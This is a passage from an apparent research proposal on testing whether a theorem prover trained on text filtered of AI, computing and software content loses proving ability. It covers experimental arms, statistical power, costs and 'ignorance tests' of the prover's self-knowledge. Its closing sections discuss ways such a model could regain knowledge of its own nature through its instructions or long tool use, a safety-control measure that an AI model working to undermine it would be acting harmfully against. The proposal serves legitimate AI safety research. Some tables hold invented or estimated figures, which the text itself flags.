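Making up a 3-point deficit would take 1.6 times the search compute if each doubling helped as much as the first, and 2.3 times if each helped only as much as the last.

Researchers should report search compute and training compute separately, because the two aren't directly comparable. Sometimes more compute doesn't help at all. When Polu and Sutskever increased GPT-f from 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters, its score fell from 42.56% to 42.39%, so the formula has no sensible answer in that case.

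A single factor can also hide an uneven loss. A filtered prover might match its twin in algebra but fail nearly every problem about computable functions. Extra search could raise its overall score to the twin's level by finding more algebra proofs, without improving its results on computable functions.

### Estimates for each filter tier

The figures below are estimates, since nobody has trained these provers. They are based on the assumption that both provers are NanoProof's size and receive the same help after pretraining, that the unfiltered one solves about half of MiniF2F's test problems, and that the filtered one gets enough extra mathematics to replace the deleted text. Each row gives a tier's total effect, including the effect of everything the milder tiers remove. The compute factors are based on a gain of 6 points per doubling of compute, and a factor below 1 means that the filtered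 prover would need less compute than the unfiltered one.

| Filter tier | Estimated change in score | Compute factor | Fields that this tier adds to those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 to −1 point | 1 to 1.1 | Learning theory, approximation theory, some statistics and optimisation |
| Software | +2 to −4 points | 0.8 to 1.6 | Numerical analysis, computational algebra and number theory, computer-assisted combinatorics |
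| Theory of computation | +2 to −5 points | 0.8 to 1.8 | Computability, complexity theory, algorithmic graph theory, cryptography |
| Lean | +1 to −7 points | 0.9 to 2.2 | Type theory and other logic close to proof checkers |

The estimate for the AI tier relies mainly on *Alignment Pretraining*, where removing a tenth of a general corpus left the GSM8K score unchanged. A mathematics corpus should contain less text about AI, and olympiad problems almost never depend on it. One point on MiniF2F is about two and a half problems, so a loss of this size would probably not show up on the benchmark.

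For the software tier, proving ability could rise or fall. The gain of one or two points that Zhao and colleagues saw could carry over to proving, especially if well-structured mathematics replaced the code. But proving could also get worse, because GPT-f gained from code and the filter would also remove mixed text, which no study cited here removed by itself. The loss could exceed 4 points if the filter also deleted many step-by-step solutions.

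Removing the theory of computation should lower the MiniF2F score only slightly further, because school and undergraduate competitions rarely involve Turing machines. Most of the extra loss would come from mistaken deletions in logic and combinatorics. The loss would be larger on a benchmark with more problems from these fields. For example, if a tenth of the problems depended on the theory of computation, and the prover's success rate on those fell from 50% to 20%, the overall score would drop by 3 percentage points.

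The range for the Lean tier is widest because the loss depends on the prover's design. NanoProof would lose only pretraining text such as explanations of tactics, whereas a prover that revises whole proofs could also lose detail from Lean's error messages.

Losing self-knowledge probably contributes nothing measurable to any of these figures, because a prover like NanoProof has no obvious use for it. For agents that work on one theorem for days, the published evidence isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect, or even its direction.

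Filtering should do the most damage in fields of mathematics that share vocabulary with the deleted text, much as models trained without medical text lost some biology. The third tier would deliberately remove most of computability and complexity theory. Numerical analysis is also vulnerable. The proof that Newton's method converges needs no computer, but the papers and textbooks that explain the method are full of programs, rounding errors and running times. Euclidean geometry, classical inequalities and most of group theory should be nearly unaffected.

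## Running the comparison and reading the result

Filtering should lower the score of a prover of NanoProof's size by a few points at most. Missing mathematics, missing code or missing self-knowledge could each cause the loss, and comparing the filtered prover with its unfiltered twin measures only the total. Researchers therefore need other versions of the prover, called arms, that train on different parts of the deleted text.

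### Five versions of the prover

Suppose the researchers filter at the software tier, which removes text about AI, computers and software. They would train these five arms on the same number of tokens:

| Arm | Pretraining text | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | The original corpus | The total cost of filtering |
| Filtered prover | The filtered corpus, plus extra mathematics to replace the deleted text | Whether a prover can do without the deleted text |
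| Random deletion | The original corpus minus an equal amount of randomly chosen text, plus the same extra mathematics | Whether any large deletion does the same harm |
| Computing add-back | The filtered corpus plus the deleted text about computers and software, but nothing about AI | How much of the loss comes from missing code and computing |
| Self-description add-back | The filtered corpus plus descriptions of language models and provers | Whether facts about what the prover is improve its proofs |

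Random deletion is a fair control only if the replacement text keeps the two training sets similar in everything except computing. If the filter deletes many technical pages and the researchers replace them with school exercises, the filtered prover will lose technical writing as well as computing. O'Brien and colleagues faced this problem with biology. In one of their models, they replaced deleted documents with others that their word list had flagged but their classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Here, the researchers could use mathematics that a word list had wrongly flagged as computing.

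Adding the computing text back produces the same corpus as filtering with the AI tier, so a group that compares filter tiers will already have trained a model on it.

The self-description arm takes more care. Most existing text about AI describes chatbots, so the researchers would have to write some of the descriptions themselves. These should explain that a network learns from mathematical text and writes proofs that a program checks. They should contain no mathematics or advice about Lean, which could help the prover without giving it self-knowledge. This arm matters more for provers that reason in words than for NanoProof. It also checks the ignorance tests, which should detect what a prover has learned from these descriptions.

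Add-back arms don't always need a full training run. *Alignment Pretraining* started from a partly or fully pretrained model and added text about AI behaviour only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training. In tests before post-training, these late additions changed the models' answers more than additions spread throughout training did. The same shortcut should work for self-descriptions if the filtered prover gets an equal amount of extra training on neutral text. It is riskier for code, because a prover may need to see code early to benefit from it.

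### What has to stay the same

All five arms should have the same network design, tokenizer and starting weights. They should fine-tune on the same Mathlib proofs, attempt theorems from the same collection during reinforcement learning, and have the same search budget in the final test. Reinforcement learning can't be identical, because each prover trains on its own successful proofs. A prover that starts slightly ahead will find more proofs to learn from and may increase its lead. The researchers should score every arm before and after reinforcement learning.

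The researchers should check each proof and its statement and, like *MerLean-Prover* (2026), reject any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, can bias the result too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random settings on models of different sizes. About 8% of the settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. If researchers tune the settings on unfiltered text and reuse them for every arm, a small filtered prover might do worse only because the settings don't suit it. They should put equal effort into tuning each arm, using problems excluded from the final test.

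### How many problems the test needs

MiniF2F has 244 test problems. If a prover solves half of them, the standard error of its score, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 244) = 3.2 percentage points

For the difference between two independent scores, this grows by a factor of √2. To be distinguishable at the 95% level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large gap only one time in twenty, the scores must differ by

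1.96 × √2 × 3.2 = 8.9 points

With 672 problems, the number in PutnamBench, the threshold is 5.3 points. A true difference of that size would cross it only about half the time. For the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would have to be 12.7 points on MiniF2F's 244 problems or 7.6 points on PutnamBench's 672. A single run of each prover on MiniF2F would therefore almost certainly miss a loss of one or two points.

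The researchers can do much better by comparing the provers problem by problem. These invented results show how:

| | Filtered prover solves it | Filtered prover fails |
|---|---|---|
| Twin solves it | 102 | 30 |
| Twin fails | 20 | 92 |

The 194 problems on which the provers agree don't affect the difference between their scores. The twin is ahead by 10 problems, or 4.1 points. The margin of error depends on the 50 problems on which they disagree, and is about 1.96 × √50, or 14 problems (5.7 points). The gap is still too small to distinguish from chance, but the margin is much narrower than 8.9 points. If the provers disagreed on only 24 problems, the margin would be 3.9 points.

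Repeating the test also helps, because a prover that samples its tactics at random may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting:

gap = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²/K + τ²/K) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of problems and K is the number of times each prover runs through the whole test. ω² measures how much the gap between the provers' true success rates varies from problem to problem, while σ² and τ² measure how much each prover's results vary from run to run. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for both σ² and τ², the smallest detectable gap on 244 problems falls from 12.0 points with one run to 6.8 with ten. On 672 problems, it falls from 7.2 to 4.1. If the score is pass@16, each run is a new set of 16 attempts at every problem.

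A comparison of twin models should detect smaller differences than these figures suggest, because the twins would probably find the same problems hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from a coding test with 164 problems. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. When the models also answered each problem many times, a difference of 2 to 4 points was enough.

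Repeating the test doesn't remove luck in training. Kripner and Straka ran NanoProof's reinforcement learning three times and got scores between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation problems, but all three runs started from the same pretrained and fine-tuned network, so the spread leaves out any luck in pretraining. Suppose that scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points when the whole process was repeated with new random seeds. The difference between one filtered prover and one twin would then have a margin of error of 4.2 points from training luck alone. Averaging over five of each would cut it to about 1.9.

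### Showing that there is no loss

A difference too small to distinguish from chance doesn't show that the provers are equally good. In the invented example, the filtered prover could be anywhere from 1.6 points better than its twin to almost 10 points worse. To claim that filtering did no important harm, the researchers have to decide before seeing any scores how large a loss they will tolerate, then show that the true loss is smaller.

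*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to look for changes in models' behaviour. It also checks that the method finds no difference between two samples from the same model and that it detects known changes. For the provers, the researchers could compare two unfiltered twins that differ only in their random seeds. They could then train a third with 30% less compute and check that the test detects its weaker performance.

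Suppose the researchers will tolerate a loss of 3 points and the provers disagree on a fifth of the problems. If filtering does no harm, they need about 1,750 problems for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 3 points, before accounting for random variation between training runs. MiniF2F is far too small, but the researchers could set aside some of the translated statements meant for reinforcement learning before training begins. They should group near-duplicates together when they calculate the margin of error. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times larger.

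A prover of this size would solve almost none of PutnamBench's 672 problems, so PutnamBench is no substitute. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), an improved prover with about 8 billion parameters solved 25 of them, and one with about 32 billion solved 110. Even the prover built by Leang and colleagues, which solves 93% of MiniF2F, solved only 93 PutnamBench problems, or 14%. Scoring near 50% took a system as strong as Seed-Prover, which solved 329 problems according to the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). PutnamBench would suit twins of about that strength.

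### Why one size is not enough

The effect of filtering may change as provers grow, so the researchers should estimate the compute factor (how many times as much compute the filtered prover needs to match its twin) at several sizes, much as Rathi and Radford did for models trained without medical text. If the factor is 1.2 at every size, the filtered prover needs about 20% more compute regardless of size. If it climbs from 1.2 to 1.5 and then 2, filtering hurts larger provers more.

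Comparing how well the provers predict text would take less compute than counting proofs, but it could mislead. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier research in which models that predicted text equally well had the same abilities, provided they had trained on the same data, and the five arms train on different data. A better shortcut is to fine-tune them all on the same Mathlib proofs, then measure the probability each assigns to the next tactic in human-written proofs it hasn't seen. NanoProof's developers held back about 29,000 such steps, enough to detect small differences. This would give early warning of a loss of proving ability, but the researchers would still have to count proofs to measure it.

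Small experiments can partly predict the results of larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compared models trained on 25 corpora and found that, in about 80% of pairs, the corpus that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. One error in five is tolerable when choosing among training sets, but it's a serious risk when the whole experiment rests on one comparison. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until they are trained with a great deal of compute. Tiny provers might all fail the harder problems, which would hide any difference between the arms.

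### What it would cost

One complete run of NanoProof took about 289 processor-hours, 44 of them for the final test. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, costs $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices one run would cost about $800 to $1,000, though NanoProof used older chips, which should be cheaper. Five arms with five random seeds each would cost $20,000 to $26,000. A larger test, with four attempts at each of 1,750 problems, would add about 80 processor-hours per prover at the same speed. The estimate also leaves out tuning, smaller versions of the prover, and the work of building and checking the filter.

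The models in *Alignment Pretraining*, with 6.9 billion parameters, each took about 20,000 H100-hours to pretrain.

| Version | H100-hours | Cost at October 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| One 6.9-billion-parameter pretraining run | 20,000 | $55,000 to $71,000 |
| Five arms, one seed each | 100,000 | $274,000 to $353,000 |
| Five arms, three seeds each | 300,000 | $820,000 to $1.06 million |
| One late add-back, using the last 9% of training | 1,800 | $5,000 to $6,400 |

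These figures are for 550 billion tokens, about four times the size of the full Nemotron-CC-Math collection, so a single pass through that collection would cost about a quarter as much. They exclude reinforcement learning, which could cost more than pretraining if the researchers wanted a prover close to AlphaProof's strength.

A sensible plan would be to train all five arms at NanoProof's size first. If filtering did little harm there, the researchers could train just the filtered prover and its twin at the larger size, and add the other arms only if a gap appeared between those two.

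### How to read the results

| Result | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No important loss, and the prover passes the ignorance tests | Proving at this level doesn't need descriptive self-knowledge | Repeat with a stronger prover |
| No important loss, but the prover fails the ignorance tests or the tests are too weak | Filtering is cheap, but the prover may still know what it is | Find the leak or improve the tests |
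| Random deletion causes the same loss | The change in the amount or mix of text explains the loss, whatever its subject | Use a larger corpus or better replacement text |
| Restoring computing text removes the loss | Missing code or computing explains the loss | Test the computing add-back arm for ignorance of AI |
| Only restoring self-descriptions removes the loss | Self-knowledge probably helps at this level | Repeat with new seeds and newly written descriptions |
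| The gap grows with size | Filtering may cost a frontier prover much more | Find out which add-back arm closes the gap at the largest size |

If restoring computing text removes the loss, the experiment has still produced a useful prover. The computing add-back arm is trained on text about computers but none about AI. If it passes the tests for ignorance of AI, it is a prover that performs as well as its twin but lacks self-knowledge. It would lack some of the safety benefit of the stricter filter, since it might infer what it is from what it learned about computers.

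The most surprising result would be a drop in proving performance that goes away only when self-descriptions are restored to the training text, so that result needs the most checking. Four comparisons at the 95% level can produce at least one false positive nearly one time in five, and this result requires one arm to recover while another doesn't. The researchers should also check whether the prover uses the restored facts. If longer training or a different filter closes the gap without those facts, self-knowledge was useful but not necessary.

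The results may also be mixed. For example, restoring computing text might recover half the loss, while restoring self-descriptions recovers none of it. The other half could be due to missing mathematics that the filter deleted by mistake and neither add-back arm restored. The researchers could test this by restoring that mathematics in another arm.

### Why a success is more informative than a failure

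If the filtered prover lacks self-knowledge, its score shows that self-knowledge isn't necessary for proving at that level, even if its twin scores higher. Suppose the filtered prover solves 46% of the problems and the twin solves 51%. The gap is evidence that the deleted text was useful, but the filtered prover still reached 46% without self-knowledge.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The filter might have removed useful step-by-step solutions, or cut sentences that a proof needed. The training settings might have suited unfiltered text better, or the researchers might have stopped reinforcement learning too soon. Even ruling out all of these wouldn't show that self-knowledge is necessary, because someone else might succeed with a cleaner filter or more compute.

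This difference also affects how many attempts the researchers can fairly make. To show that an ignorant prover can reach some level, they can try ten filters and keep the best result, as long as they check it on fresh problems and fresh ignorance tests. But they can't measure how much filtering hurts performance by comparing the best of ten filtered provers with a single twin, because the filtered side would have had ten chances to get a lucky result.

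A strong prover that shows no self-knowledge would still be weaker evidence than a counterexample in mathematics. Its score is easy to verify, but the claim that it lacks self-knowledge rests on tests that found none, and better tests might find some later. If the researchers publish the filtered corpus and the trained prover, others can keep testing for it.

### Whether a small prover can tell us about large ones

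One objection is that nobody expected a prover like NanoProof to need self-knowledge, so its success would be uninformative. The strongest provers are very different. *MerLean-Prover* runs Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, in a harness and solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, which are far too hard for NanoProof. A general model that plans a long proof and manages its own notes has many more chances to use facts about itself.

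The objection is largely correct, because extending the trend from small provers to the frontier would be mostly guesswork. Suppose that filtering costs 1 point at 100 million parameters, 2 points at 300 million and 3 points at 1 billion, each with a margin of error of 2 points. Extending a straight line through these results, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a predicted loss of 7 points at 100 billion parameters, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Even if the trend does follow a straight line, the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to 14 points. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and they expect comparisons of training data to need different techniques from their own.

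The small experiment is still worth doing first. It would show whether the filter, the ignorance tests and the add-back arms work, at a tiny fraction of the cost of testing them on a frontier model. If filtering badly damaged even a small prover and only computing text repaired it, developers would also know to keep that text when training a larger one.

The next useful target would be a filtered prover at AlphaProof's level, because AlphaProof's design gives the network little use for self-knowledge. A success would apply to olympiad problems, but not to the long projects that general models now work on. According to Kripner and Straka, it's an open question whether small provers that rely on search can compete with large general models at equal compute. If they can, a filtered prover might get much closer to the frontier without becoming a general model.

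### Whether ignorance would last in use

After the experiment ends, a prover can also learn what it is from its instructions. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, first tells the model that it is "an expert Lean 4 theorem-proving agent". Its instructions also mention a workspace, tools for editing files and a command that compiles the proof. If the model gives up before using 10% of its budget, another message tells it that it hasn't worked hard enough. A filtered prover that could read these instructions would learn from a few sentences much of what the researchers had removed from its training text.

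This doesn't undermine a successful comparison if the prover received no such instructions during the test, because it would still have proved the theorems without the knowledge. But this does limit the safety benefit, which lasts only as long as users control what the prover reads. They would have to keep descriptions of AI and computers out of its inputs, clear its notes between tasks, and repeat the ignorance tests after any further training.

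For a prover that reads English, the same weakness allows an extra experiment that doesn't require training another model. The researchers could give the filtered prover a short description of what it is before some problems and an equally long passage about something else before others. If the description improved its score, that would be direct evidence that self-knowledge helps. If it made no difference, the prover might have failed to understand it, so the researchers would first have to check that the prover could answer questions about the description.

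Long projects are the hardest case because a prover that works for days with files, search tools and error messages might work out that it is operating a machine, even if nobody tells it. The researchers could regularly check a saved copy of its working notes for such inferences. If they appeared only after many hours, limiting the prover to short tasks with a fresh start each time would preserve most of the benefit but rule out the longest proofs.
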